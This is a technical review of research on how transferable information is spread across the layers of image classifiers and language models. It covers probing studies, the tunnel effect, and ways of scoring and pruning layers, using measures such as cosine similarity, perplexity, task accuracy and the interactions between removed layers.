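The main difficulty in applying this argument to language models is that next-token prediction is a much broader target than a class label. Choosing one of ten classes takes at most 3.3 bits per image. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes up to 15.6 bits, and a language model makes this choice at every position. Predicting the next word of a legal contract or a chess commentary may require knowledge that many other tasks would also use. The encoders of Garnier-Brun and colleagues are a small-scale example. After training to fill in missing tokens, they needed far fewer labelled examples to learn to identify the root of the tree, even with all their layers frozen. This shows that their final features were useful for a task outside their original training.

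The transformer architecture also limits the pressure to keep only the information needed to predict the token at each position. After the last layer, the residual stream at a position is used only for that prediction. Before then, attention sublayers at other positions can still read it, so other information in the stream can be useful too.

*A theory of platonic representations in language models* works out what the best possible predictor would do on a hierarchical grammar. The predictor first climbs from the tokens to the highest hidden symbols, then descends level by level to the next token, which takes seven steps when the grammar has four levels of rules. The theory allows information to fade once the descent has used it, and fading by half at each step matched trained transformers well. This implies that late layers lose general information gradually. The theory also counts against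 premise 1, because the first steps of the climb are specific to one language. Some trained transformers seem to use a shortcut that completes the whole descent in a single final layer, so the pressure would affect very little of those networks.

### The tunnel effect

Image classifiers provide the most direct evidence that late layers can lose transferable information. In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe on each layer of several networks to predict the classes the network was trained on. Accuracy rose through the early layers and levelled off well before the output. They call the layers that build up this accuracy the extractor and the rest the tunnel, with the boundary where a probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the boundary was at layer 7 of the 19-layer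 VGG-19 and at layer 20 of the 34-layer ResNet-34, which has residual connections. Inside the tunnel of VGG-19, images of the same class moved closer together, and the activations shrank to about as many dimensions as there were classes.

This compression hurt transfer. When the researchers trained new probes on the same networks to recognise ten classes from another collection, CIFAR-100, the best layer was usually the last one before the tunnel, and accuracy fell in the layers after it. The fall fits premise 2, but the position of the best layer conflicts with a simple reading of premise 1, which would make the first layer best for transfer. The 2014 transfer test favours early layers more, because the new layers it trains can compute functions that a linear probe can't.

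The tunnel was general in some respects. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, saving a copy after each stage. With the second tunnel, the first extractor reached 92.5% accuracy on the first task, compared with 92.0% with its original tunnel. Apparently, the tunnel compressed whatever classes it received, and the features that differed between the tasks were in the extractor. This result did not hold on a harder problem. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, ran a similar test with ResNet-18 and two sets of 50 ImageNet classes, and swapping the tunnels cut accuracy on the first set from 74% to 54%.

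The weights in the tunnel of VGG-19 settled early in training and changed less than those in the extractor, the reverse of the bottom-up order. But when Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel weights to their starting values, performance became much worse. A probe can therefore come close to full accuracy at one layer while the network still depends on the layers after it.

Tunnels do not form in every network. Harun and colleagues trained 64 image models, including vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. For each model, they divided a probe's accuracy at the second-to-last layer by its accuracy at the best layer, and averaged this ratio over eight unfamiliar datasets. The average was below 80% in 39 models, which they classed as having strong tunnels, and at least 95% in four, which they classed as having negligible ones.

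Varied training data shortened or weakened the tunnel. Randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised the average share of accuracy retained from 64% to 78%. Training on more classes helped even when the total number of images stayed at 10,000, but more images per class made little difference. Higher image resolution also helped. Added depth lowered the share retained, from 89% in an 11-layer network to 69% in a 17-layer version. The choice between a transformer and a convolutional network mattered least of the factors analyzed.

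The same researchers also examined eight widely used models trained on the full 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Six of them, including all four vision transformers, had no tunnel, and the two versions of ResNet-50 had weak ones. Under the researchers' revised hypothesis, the extractor grows as the training data becomes more diverse, and with enough diversity it takes up the whole network.

Both teams studied only images. If the revised hypothesis carries over to text, a language model trained on varied documents should have a short tunnel or none, though the model's depth would tend to lengthen it. Without a tunnel, a linear probe for a new task would be as accurate on the last layers as on the middle ones, and premise 2 would fail by that measure.

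## What probes and transfer tests find in transformers

Transformers trained on text show a milder version of the tunnel effect found in image classifiers. A probe for a new task is usually most accurate somewhere in the middle of the network. It is less accurate on the first layers, and often only slightly less accurate on the last ones.

### Recurrent networks and transformers in 2019

In *Linguistic Knowledge and Transferability of Contextual Representations* (2019), Liu, Gardner and colleagues compared layers on seventeen English tasks. Some tasks tested grammar, such as naming a word's part of speech, and others tested meaning, such as judging whether an event took place. For example, "Jo didn't remember to leave" implies that Jo stayed, but "Jo didn't remember leaving" does not. For each task, they froze a pretrained model and trained a linear probe on the vectors from one layer at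 a time. This is a strict transfer test because only the probe is trained, so it favours layers whose information a linear classifier can use directly.

The models were recurrent networks and transformers. Recurrent networks, the older design, read a text one word at a time and carry a running summary forward. The recurrent models were two versions of ELMo, with two and four layers. The transformers were a six-layer version of ELMo, a 12-layer decoder from OpenAI, and two versions of BERT, with 12 and 24 layers.

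In the recurrent networks, the first layer transferred best, and on most tasks it beat a weighted mix of all the layers. Premises 1 and 2 predict this. In the transformers, the best layer varied from task to task and was usually near the middle. A weighted mix beat the best single layer on most tasks, so no single layer held all the useful information in an accessible form.

Liu and colleagues proposed that information specific to the pretraining task leaves less room for features useful in other tasks, because every layer's vector has the same length. Pretraining optimizes only for its own task, so the model learns those other features incidentally. To test the proposed trade-off, they took the three versions of ELMo, which share training data and objective, and retrained the output classifier on each layer to perform the pretraining task, predicting the next and previous words. In the recurrent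 versions, higher layers generally gave lower perplexity. In the transformer, the top layer was best, but the layers below it did not improve steadily. Across all three models, the layers that predicted words better tended to do worse on the seventeen tasks.

That result fits the trade-off, but it is a correlation across a dozen layers in three small models. The argument from fixed vector length is also weaker for large transformers, because their vectors can hold a lot of information at once, as the multilingual evidence shows.

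Another experiment is relevant to whether next-word prediction is a narrow target. Liu and colleagues trained the two-layer recurrent ELMo from scratch on twelve different objectives, each time on the Penn Treebank, a collection of parsed sentences. They then froze each network and probed it on nine target tasks. Predicting neighbouring words gave the most transferable features on average. The top layer scored 65.8 points after this training, compared with 48.4 to 64.2 after training on the other eleven objectives, which were all linguistic labelling tasks. For a particular target task, training on a closely related task often worked better than predicting neighbouring words.

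The best layer also changed with the amount of training data. With the Penn Treebank alone, layer 0 of the word-prediction model scored highest, at 66.5. This layer builds a vector from a word's spelling, without using the surrounding words. With the much larger Billion Word Benchmark, layer 0 scored 64.4, layer 1 scored 79.1 and layer 2 scored 77.7. The extra data didn't improve layer 0 but raised the other two layers by 12 to 13 points, so a layer's position doesn't determine how transferable it is.

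### The order of linguistic tasks in BERT

People often cite a second 2019 study, Tenney, Das and Pavlick's *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, as evidence that early layers are general. The researchers looked for the depth at which BERT makes different kinds of linguistic information available. The pipeline in the title is the fixed sequence in which older language software tagged parts of speech, parsed the sentence, worked out who did what to whom (semantic roles), and decided which expressions refer to the same thing (coreference). The probes covered eight such tasks. Each received only the vectors of the words it had to label, so any information about the rest of the sentence had to come from BERT.

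Tenney and colleagues computed a task's typical depth in two ways. In one, the probe reads a weighted mix of all the layers and learns the weights during its training. If layer $\ell$ gets weight $s_\ell$, and the weights sum to one, the centre of gravity is

$$\bar{E}_s = \sum_{\ell=0}^{L} \ell \, s_\ell.$$

The other method trains a series of probes, each with access to one more layer than the last. Let $S_\ell$ be the score of the probe that can read layers 0 to $\ell$, and let $\Delta_\ell = S_\ell - S_{\ell-1}$ be the gain from adding layer $\ell$. The expected layer is the average depth of the gains:

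$$\bar{E}_\Delta = \frac{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \ell \, \Delta_\ell}{\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \Delta_\ell}.$$

Suppose a probe on a four-layer model scores 80 with the embeddings alone, then 86, 88, 88 and 89 as it gains access to each layer. The gains are 6, 2, 0 and 1, so the expected layer is (1×6 + 2×2 + 3×0 + 4×1)/9, or about 1.6. This calculation leaves out the 80 points available from the embeddings. The omission matters for easy tasks such as part-of-speech tagging, where BERT's embeddings alone were enough to get 89% of tags right.

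On both measures, the tasks followed roughly the order of the old pipeline: parts of speech, then phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. The general order was the same in the 12-layer and 24-layer versions of BERT. Grammatical information tended to be concentrated in a few layers, while information about meaning was spread over most of the network.

The two measures gave different results for absolute depth. In the 24-layer model, the largest gains for many tasks came in layers 1 to 7, but the mixing weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since a probe can guess the labels of many examples from shallow statistics and needs more depth only for the hard ones.

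The pipeline order shows that low-level features come before high-level ones. This is weaker than premise 1, because it does not show that part-of-speech features serve more tasks than coreference features do. The layer-by-layer gains are more relevant, because a probe on layer 10 benefits from everything that layers 1 to 9 have written, whereas $\Delta_{10}$ is closer to what layer 10 itself adds. By this measure, BERT's early layers add the most information for many different tasks, although part of their lead is due to coming first and so getting credit for the easy examples.

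#### Challenges to the pipeline

The order holds on average but often fails for single sentences. In one example from Tenney and colleagues, a baseball report says that a player "smoked toronto in the playoffs". Probes on early layers label Toronto as a place. The label changes to an organisation, the team, after deeper layers have established that Toronto is what the player smoked. The model here uses the role of the name to correct its type, although it usually classifies names before it assigns roles.

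De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, probed a Dutch model and multilingual BERT. They found that even the information for part-of-speech tagging was spread over different parts of the network, and suggested combining layers instead of choosing the one with the best overall score. An average depth can hide this spread. For example, a task with half its gains at layer 2 and half at layer 10 has an expected layer of 6, although layer 6 contributes no gain.

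Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, built a probe that accounts for a token's position in the sentence, the stage of training and the random seed, as well as layer depth. They found regularities stronger than the one with depth, and concluded that depth may not be the best way to explain how BERT works.

### Middle layers in newer models

Later work moved from linguistic labels to practical tasks, and from BERT to the decoders now in common use. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) used each layer of several models to turn texts into vectors, then tested the vectors on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models included BERT, the decoders Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which is not a transformer. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer beat the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage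 points, and the best layer was often around the middle. Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer can become too specialised for the pretraining objective, and that middle layers keep enough information while discarding low-level noise.

They also measured how compressed each layer's vectors were. In decoders, the vectors in the middle layers spread over markedly fewer directions than those in the layers before and after, while compression in BERT changed less with depth. Compression accompanied poor transfer in the image classifiers with a tunnel, but in these decoders it occurs at about the depth where transfer is best, so compression alone doesn't show that a layer has become specialised.

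Comparing the last layer with the best of all the others exaggerates the difference, because the best of several dozen layers will beat any fixed layer a little by luck. In *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) therefore also tested one fixed depth for all models. They probed nine decoders from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters, on 24 classification tasks in 31 languages. Each probe took the average of a text's token vectors as input. The best depth was around 70% in the Qwen3 models and near 50% in the other two families, so they chose 60%, which is the nineteenth layer of a 32-layer model.

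They also varied where in the layer the probe reads from. Besides the residual stream, they tried the outputs of the attention and MLP sublayers, the activations inside the MLP, and the normalised copy of the stream that each sublayer takes as input. For language models, the MLP's normalised input usually worked best. The table gives the average accuracy of a probe on the last layer's residual stream, and the change in percentage points from moving the probe.

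| Model | Last layer, stream (%) | 60% depth, stream | 60% depth, MLP's normalised input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.5 | +0.6 | +2.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.6 | +0.1 | +2.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 57.6 | +0.7 | +3.5 |
| Llama 3 1B | 56.6 | −1.1 | +2.0 |
| Llama 3 3B | 58.9 | +0.8 | +2.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.9 | +1.3 | +2.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 59.1 | +0.2 | +2.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 60.9 | +0.8 | +2.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 61.5 | +1.0 | +2.6 |

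Probing the stream itself at 60% depth instead of at the last layer gained only about half a point on average, and lost a point in one model. Most of the improvement came from reading the normalised copy. Normalising rescales each token's vector and adds no information, so much of the gain probably reflects how easily a linear probe can read the vectors. Because the probe averages over tokens, normalising also stops a few very large vectors from dominating the average. These results give premise 2 only weak support, since the last layers of current decoders are only slightly worse for new tasks. Odonnat and colleagues also chose the 60% depth after seeing results from the same nine models, so even this small advantage may shrink in other models.

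#### Image transformers and the distance between tasks

When the same researchers probed 15 image transformers on 18 datasets, probes instead worked best in the last layer, on the activations inside its MLP rather than the residual stream. This agrees with Harun and colleagues' finding that vision transformers trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes had no tunnel.

Odonnat and colleagues trained probes on ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs and tested them on versions with added noise, blur or snow. As the corruption got more severe, the layer whose probe performed best came earlier. Yosinski and colleagues define a layer's generality relative to a second task, so a late layer can be general for photographs like those it was trained on but specific for less similar ones.

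The middle layers of one pretrained image model gave the best accuracy on an unfamiliar dataset. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on that dataset, accuracy rose steadily from layer to layer, up to the last. What the last layers specialise in evidently depends on the most recent training objective.

#### Word order and word meaning

Probes for single properties show more clearly what happens in late layers. In *Late Transformer Layers Recode Syntax Canonically*, Zacharopoulos, Tsoukala and colleagues (2026) used Greek, whose word order is flexible because case endings mark the subject and object. Each pair of sentences had the same words and meaning, but in one version the verb of a relative clause came before its subject. They probed Llama-Krikri-8B, a 32-layer Greek version of Llama 3.1, for the word order of each sentence. The probes were most accurate in the middle layers and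 fell towards chance in the last ones.

Zacharopoulos and colleagues then trained one probe on layers 20 to 31 and tested it on each earlier layer. It ranked the early-layer sentences in the wrong order more often than chance, and the signs of the probe weights reversed at around layer 22. They infer that late layers re-encode the sentence in a form closer to the standard order, rather than simply losing word order. They also stress that the late probe labelled 99.3% of the verb-first sentences as standard. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe also labelled 98% of the standard sentences as standard. A change in the general size of the activations between early and late layers could put almost every sentence on one side of the probe's threshold, but it would less easily explain the reversed ranking.

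However, the probes use only four summary statistics of each layer's activations (mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis), not the thousands of numbers in the stream, so near-chance accuracy in the last layers does not show that those layers have lost the word order. Zacharopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that only an intervention, such as ablating the late layers, could establish what effect the change has.

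Lad and colleagues trained linear probes to decide whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, such as "bank" in "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". Accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked in the middle and then fell, but no layer in their main results got much above 60%, and guessing gives 50%. At the depth of the peak, the logit lens still gave predictions spread over many tokens. They interpret this as a sign that the model has computed these features but not yet used them for its prediction.

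Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) tested how well a probe can infer a word's semantic class from its contextual vector in BERT. The probe was highly accurate in the top layers. Context had its strongest effects in the lower layers, and nearby words were mostly enough to produce them. Lad and colleagues also found that attention in the early layers of decoders falls mainly on nearby tokens. A mid-network peak in probe accuracy is compatible with these findings, because the peak reflects processing that earlier layers have already done.

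### Freezing, resetting and inheriting layers

Probes leave the model unchanged, but other experiments come closer to the 2014 transfer test by training part of the network on the new task. In *What Would Elsa Do?* (2019), Lee, Tang and Lin froze the lower layers of BERT and the related model RoBERTa at their pretrained weights and fine-tuned the rest. Fine-tuning only the last quarter of the layers was enough to reach 90% of the original quality. This suggests that new tasks can reuse most of a transformer's layers largely unchanged, not just the early ones. But some quality was still lost, and part of that loss could come from the mismatch between frozen and retrained layers that Yosinski and colleagues found in their control.

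Researchers can test whether pretrained layers help with a new task by resetting their weights to random values and then fine-tuning the whole model. If accuracy is lower than without the reset, the pretrained weights in those layers were useful for the task. Tamkin, Singh and colleagues applied this test to BERT in *Investigating Transferability in Pretrained Language Models* (2020). They found that the layers where a probe for a task did well were neither necessary nor sufficient for high accuracy on that task after fine-tuning. The benefit of a layer's pretrained weights also varied greatly with the amount of fine-tuning data. Some weights that helped a lot when data was plentiful made almost no difference when it was scarce.

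In *Revisiting Few-sample BERT Fine-tuning* (2021), Zhang, Wu and colleagues reset the top few layers of BERT to random weights before fine-tuning on small datasets, and this often improved the results. This supports premise 2 more directly than the probes do, because it shows that the pretrained weights in those layers can be a worse starting point for a new task than random ones. But the evidence comes from BERT on tasks other than its pretraining task, so it may not carry over to a decoder that still has to predict the next token.

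Sanyal and colleagues (2024) built smaller decoders from larger ones using Inheritune, a method that copies the first few layers of a trained model, trains them further, and adds layers until the new model performs as well as the old one. A 16-layer version of GPT-2 medium matched the standard 24-layer version. This shows that early layers are a good foundation for the same task, next-token prediction, but is little evidence of their value for other tasks. Early layers also have an advantage unrelated to generality, because they take the embeddings as input and so work in a new model immediately, while copied late layers would receive input unlike any they were trained on.

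Unlike layer removal, all of these methods retrain the model. A reset layer stays in the network and can learn something new, so the experiment measures how useful the layer's old weights are as a starting point. They can be of very little use even if the original model cannot work without that layer.

### What a probe can and cannot show

How much information a probe finds at each layer depends partly on the type of probe. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, trained classifiers on activations from 25 models to recover a word's dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked", and its inflection, such as past tense. Linear classifiers recovered the dictionary form with 80 to 100% accuracy in the first layers and much less accurately in the last ones. The drop was steepest for Turkish, from 95% to 25%. Small neural networks trained on the same activations did better, and their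 accuracy fell less with depth. So later layers retain more of a word's identity than a linear classifier can recover. Accuracy on inflection stayed at 90 to 100% in nearly all cases with either kind of classifier, so low-level features need not fade with depth.

A stronger probe may score higher because it computes the answer itself, not because it finds information that was already there. Liu and colleagues compared several probes on ELMo, a two-layer recurrent model. For detecting grammatical errors, a linear probe scored 29.4 and an MLP probe 47.5. A small recurrent probe, which can also combine information from neighbouring words, scored 48.9. Because the recurrent probe improved so little on the MLP, the vectors must already have contained most of what the task needed, though not in linear form. For naming the phrase three levels above a word in the sentence's parse tree, the linear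 probe scored 67.5, the MLP 78.8 and the recurrent probe 85.0. The recurrent probe's gain over the MLP came from combining words, so it was doing part of the task that the model had not done.

Probes can also memorise. If "walked" always has the same label, a probe may learn the label for each word instead of anything about past tense. One check is to give each word a random but consistent label and train the same probe on those labels. Selectivity, which is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the random one, is better evidence than accuracy alone.

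None of these checks shows that the model uses what the probe finds. The 2026 version of the study by Li and Subramani also tested steering, which means adding a vector to a layer's activations to change the model's behavior. In models that strongly compress their middle layers, steering was less effective in those layers, even though probes there remained accurate.

Lad and colleagues also found information in GPT-2 XL that its final predictions did not fully reflect. They trained probes on small groups of neurons to predict whether the next token would end in "-ing", and some of these probes were more accurate than the model's own predictions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since answering one yes-or-no question is easier than choosing among all tokens.

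### The depth profile

A probe on a layer reads everything that has accumulated in the residual stream up to that point, while premise 1 is about what the early layers compute, and the two vary differently with depth. In current decoders, the accumulated information is most useful for text classification 50 to 70% of the way through the layers. This contradicts the idea that a transformer's first layers hold its most transferable representation, which fits recurrent networks better.

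It does not contradict premise 1 itself. The middle layers build on the early layers' output, and in BERT the largest gains per layer came early for many linguistic tasks. The success of freezing lower layers is also consistent with the premise. But the gains per layer were measured in one family of encoders, on tasks with many easy examples, and the decoder studies that find a peak in the middle did not measure gains in this way. For decoders, premise 1 is plausible but less well tested than its popularity suggests.

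Whether premise 2 holds depends on which late layers and which tasks are considered. From the middle to the end of a decoder, text classification accuracy from the residual stream falls by about half a point. Linear probes lose much of their ability to recover word identity but almost none of their ability to recover inflection. BERT is the clearest case of specialised late layers. When it is transferred to a different task with little data, its top layers can be less useful than random weights.

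## How tolerance of removal is measured

Su and colleagues deleted 8 of Llama-3.1-8B's 32 layers in two different ways, each time repairing the model with linear maps. Deleting middle layers raised perplexity on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, from 13.7 to 22.6, while deleting deep layers raised it to 39.4. Middle layers matter little for WikiText perplexity but a lot for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. The intact model scored 68.4% on MMLU, the model missing deep layers scored 67.1%, and the model missing middle layers scored 27.0%, little better than guessing. The model missing middle layers still put at least 80% of its probability on the four answer letters, so it was not simply failing to follow the format.

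The claim that a layer can be removed is incomplete without a stated measure. Whether the layer can be removed also depends on which other layers are missing and how the model is repaired afterward.

### Scores based on similarity

The cheapest scores don't require deleting anything. They record how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream, on the assumption that a layer that changes it little is unimportant. Men, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *ShortGPT*, call their version block influence. If $h_{\ell,t}$ is the stream entering layer $\ell$ at token $t$, the block influence of the layer is

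$$\text{BI}_\ell = 1 - \mathbb{E}_t\left[\frac{h_{\ell,t}\cdot h_{\ell+1,t}}{\lVert h_{\ell,t}\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+1,t}\rVert}\right],$$

averaged over the tokens of some sample texts. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the layer's input and output. It equals 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Gromov and colleagues score a run of $n$ consecutive layers by its angular distance:

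$$d(h_\ell, h_{\ell+n}) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_\ell\cdot h_{\ell+n}}{\lVert h_\ell\rVert\,\lVert h_{\ell+n}\rVert}\right).$$

They compute the distance at the last token of each text, the only position whose stream can depend on the whole text, and average it over many texts. To remove $n$ layers, they compare every run of $n$ consecutive layers and delete the one with the smallest average distance.

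Suppose the stream has only two numbers and enters a layer as (10, 0). The layer adds (0, 1), so the output is (10, 1). The cosine is $10/\sqrt{101}$, or about 0.995, which gives a block influence of 0.005. The angle is 5.7 degrees, which gives an angular distance of 0.032. If the next layer also adds (0, 1), the distance across both layers is 0.063. If it adds (0, −1) instead, the stream returns to (10, 0) and the distance across both layers is zero, although each layer still has a block influence of 0.005. Angular distance can therefore identify a run of layers that cancel each other, which block influence can't. Both scores ignore length, so a layer that doubled the stream to (20, 0) would score zero, even though it would halve the relative weight of whatever later layers add.

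The main advantage of these scores is speed. In *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity*, Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues (2026) pruned a quarter of Llama-3-8B in about 9 minutes with a cosine score, compared with an average of 4.6 hours when they measured accuracy after each possible deletion.

Men and colleagues found that deleting layers with higher block influence tended to raise perplexity more. Even if block influence predicted the increase perfectly, it would reveal little about generality, because it measures only how much a layer changes the direction of the residual stream. It doesn't show which tasks, if any, use what the layer adds.

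### Measuring the damage directly

The alternative is to delete the layer and run the model. *Shortened LLaMA* (2024) does this for each layer and ranks the layers by the perplexity of the model without them. The early layers looked unimportant by some of the other scores it tested, which take less compute, but removing those layers caused severe drops in performance.

The increase in loss is a convenient measure of the damage from removing a layer. It equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of perplexity after removal to perplexity before. If deleting a layer raises perplexity from 10 to 12, the loss rises by ln 1.2, or about 0.18.

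For tasks with right and wrong answers, Hinostroza and colleagues measure the share of above-chance accuracy that the model loses. Let $A$ be the intact model's accuracy, $A_{-\ell}$ its accuracy without layer $\ell$, and $r$ the accuracy expected from guessing. As long as $A$ is greater than $r$, the layer's relevance to the task is

$$1 - \frac{\max(A_{-\ell} - r,\, 0)}{A - r}.$$

On a test with four options per question, random guessing gives an average accuracy of 25%. If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 65% to 45%, the margin above guessing falls from 40 points to 20, so the layer's relevance is 1 − 20/40, or 0.5. A layer whose removal improves accuracy gets a negative score.

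Models with nearly the same accuracy after layer removal can have very different perplexities. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) used the same greedy search to choose 7 layers to delete from Qwen3-8B, once by perplexity on web text and once by how strongly the model preferred the right answers to commonsense questions. Without any repair, the two shortened models averaged 61.05% and 60.99% accuracy on six reasoning tests, compared with 74.09% for the intact model. But their average perplexities on three text collections were 23 and 994. The criteria differed in both the measure and the text, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the gap. They also ran each setting with only one random seed.

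A rise in perplexity when a layer is deleted shows that next-token prediction on the chosen text depends on that layer, but a single average can't distinguish a feature that helps a little everywhere from one that helps a lot in a few places. Measuring accuracy on many separate tasks can. If deleting a layer lowers accuracy on nearly all of them, the model uses that layer broadly, which is the sense of "general" in premise 3. Task accuracy is the most informative of the simple measures, provided that the tasks are varied and the damage doesn't come mainly from later layers running on unfamiliar input.

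### A small change can be essential

Hinostroza and colleagues prove that similarity scores can completely fail to predict the effect of removing a layer. For any set of distinct inputs with class labels and any $\epsilon > 0$, there is a decoder-only transformer that labels every input correctly but gets every one wrong after losing its lowest-scoring layer, even though that layer's cosine score is only $\epsilon$.

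A version with three layers and a stream of three numbers shows how this happens. The model answers "class 0" if the first number is larger than the second and "class 1" if it is smaller. It ignores the third number. The right answer is class 0. Layer 1 adds 100 to the third number, and layer 2 adds 1 to the first. Layer 3 adds 100 times the first number to the first number and subtracts 100 from the third.

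| Stage | Intact model | Without layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| After layer 1 | (0, 1, 100) | (0, 1, 100) |
| After layer 2 | (1, 1, 100) | (deleted) |
| After layer 3 | (101, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Answer | class 0 | class 1 |

Layer 2 has a cosine score of about 0.00005, while layers 1 and 3 both score about 0.99. In this construction, layer 3 amplifies the small change that layer 2 makes, so deleting layer 2 removes 1 from the stream directly and another 100 through layer 3. The other layers make large changes in a direction that doesn't affect the answer, which inflates their scores.

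The theorem shows that such a model exists, but not that training produces one. To test the score in trained models, Hinostroza and colleagues deleted single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured the change in accuracy on ten datasets. If the score predicted this change perfectly, their correlation would be −1, since larger changes in direction would go with larger drops in accuracy. The correlation was −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo, so the score accounts for about 21%, 5% and 2% of the variation (the squares of the correlations).

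These figures leave out the first two and last two layers of each model, which were outliers and clearly important. Including them would probably have strengthened the correlations. A cosine score may therefore be good enough to separate the ends of a network from its middle, but it ranks the middle layers poorly. It gave layers the wrong rank in 93.8% of cases, though exact rank is a strict test, and ordering 28 layers at random would get 96.4% wrong.

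The cosine score clearly fails to predict the effect of removing layer 16 of OLMo. The layer's score is low, but deleting it reduced accuracy by 66% on average across the ten datasets, and to chance level on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues attribute this mismatch to the kind of amplification in their proof.

Other layers matter for some tasks but not others. Deleting layer 14 of OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a collection of mathematics problems, but by only about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a collection of programming tasks. Deleting layer 23 of Mistral raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%. Cosine scores barely differed between datasets, so they don't capture how a layer's importance depends on the task. On this evidence, OLMo's layer 14 is more specific than layer 16, although it comes earlier.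 But accuracy on both datasets measures only whether the model predicts the last token of each example, which is a narrow test of mathematics or programming.

Direct measurement was also a better way to choose which layers to prune, at least when researchers measured accuracy on the target benchmark. Hinostroza and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3-8B separately for each of eight benchmarks, using that benchmark's training questions to choose the layers. Average accuracy was 67.5% when they chose by accuracy, 59.5% by cosine score and 54.9% by perplexity, compared with 70.0% for the intact model. When they instead chose one set of layers for all eight benchmarks, using accuracy on ordinary web text, the average fell to 50.2%, compared with 60.1% using a cosine score.

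### Removing more than one layer

The cost of deleting two layers is usually not the sum of their separate costs. Suppose a model has a perplexity of 10. Without layer A it is 11, without layer B it is 12, and without both it is 20. The increases in loss are log 1.1 = 0.095, log 1.2 = 0.182 and log 2 = 0.693. If $c$ stands for the increase in loss, the interaction between the two layers is

$$c(A,B) - c(A) - c(B) = 0.693 - 0.095 - 0.182 = 0.416.$$

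With no interaction, the perplexity without both layers would have been only 13.2.

Such numbers could arise if layers A and B compute nearly the same feature, for example that the subject of the sentence is plural, and later layers need only one copy. A test that deletes one layer at a time will then show little loss in performance for either layer, no matter how many tasks use the feature.

The interaction can also be negative. Suppose that deleting either layer C or layer D alone raises perplexity from 10 to 1,000, and deleting both raises it to 2,000. Each deletion alone increases the loss by 4.6, but the two together increase it by only 5.3, because the model had already failed after the first deletion.

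Su and colleagues measured interactions on a large scale. There are more than 10 million ways to choose 8 layers out of 32, too many to test, so they paired neighbouring layers, which leaves only 1,820 ways to choose 4 pairs out of 16. They tested every set of up to six pairs in Qwen3-1.7B, Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and up to four in Qwen3-14B. Including a smaller test on single layers, they measured the loss on WikiText-2 for about 53,000 sets, each with and without repair.

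A group is critical if deleting it alone more than doubles perplexity. Each model had three to five critical groups, usually the earliest ones and always including the first. Every best set kept all of them. Pairs of critical groups had large negative interactions, like C and D in the example.

The other groups behaved like A and B. Deleting two groups that were close together reduced performance by more than the sum of the reductions from deleting each one alone. The extra reduction shrank with distance and was close to zero for groups more than about 10 layers apart.

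The reason nearby groups interact in this way is only partly clear. The interaction remained when Su and colleagues replaced each deleted group with its average output, so they conclude that it comes from the lost computation rather than from a double deletion pushing the stream especially far from its usual range. They also ruled out the idea that later layers restore a single missing update but not two. The best remaining explanation is that nearby layers compute similar functions. In Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B, groups with more similar outputs interacted more strongly, even after accounting for distance. This link was weak in Qwen3-14B and absent in Gemma-3-4B.

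Swapping weights is another way to test whether layers do similar work. Garcia (2026), in *No Free Swap*, overwrote one layer of GPT-2 Medium with a copy of another and measured how much the model's predictions changed, using KL divergence, which is zero if they don't change. The divergence was 0.036 for layers 4 and 5 and 2.60 for layers 0 and 1, so neighbours in the middle of this model can almost replace each other, but the first two layers can't. Garcia also tried exchanging the positions of two layers, so that both still run. In Qwen3-8B, deleting the layers chosen by the overwriting test raised perplexity several times more than deleting those chosen by the exchange test, while in Llama-3.1-8B the two tests did equally well.

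Because of these interactions, the importance of a layer changes as others are removed. Hinostroza and colleagues removed eight layers from Mistral, using accuracy on MathInstruct to choose them. Accuracy was 0.22 when they removed the eight layers that looked least important in the intact model, and 0.44 when they measured every remaining layer again after each deletion. *SLEB* (2024) uses the same step-by-step approach. This approach can miss the best set because it can't restore a layer deleted too early. In tests by Su and colleagues, it found the best set without repair in 13 of 20 cases.

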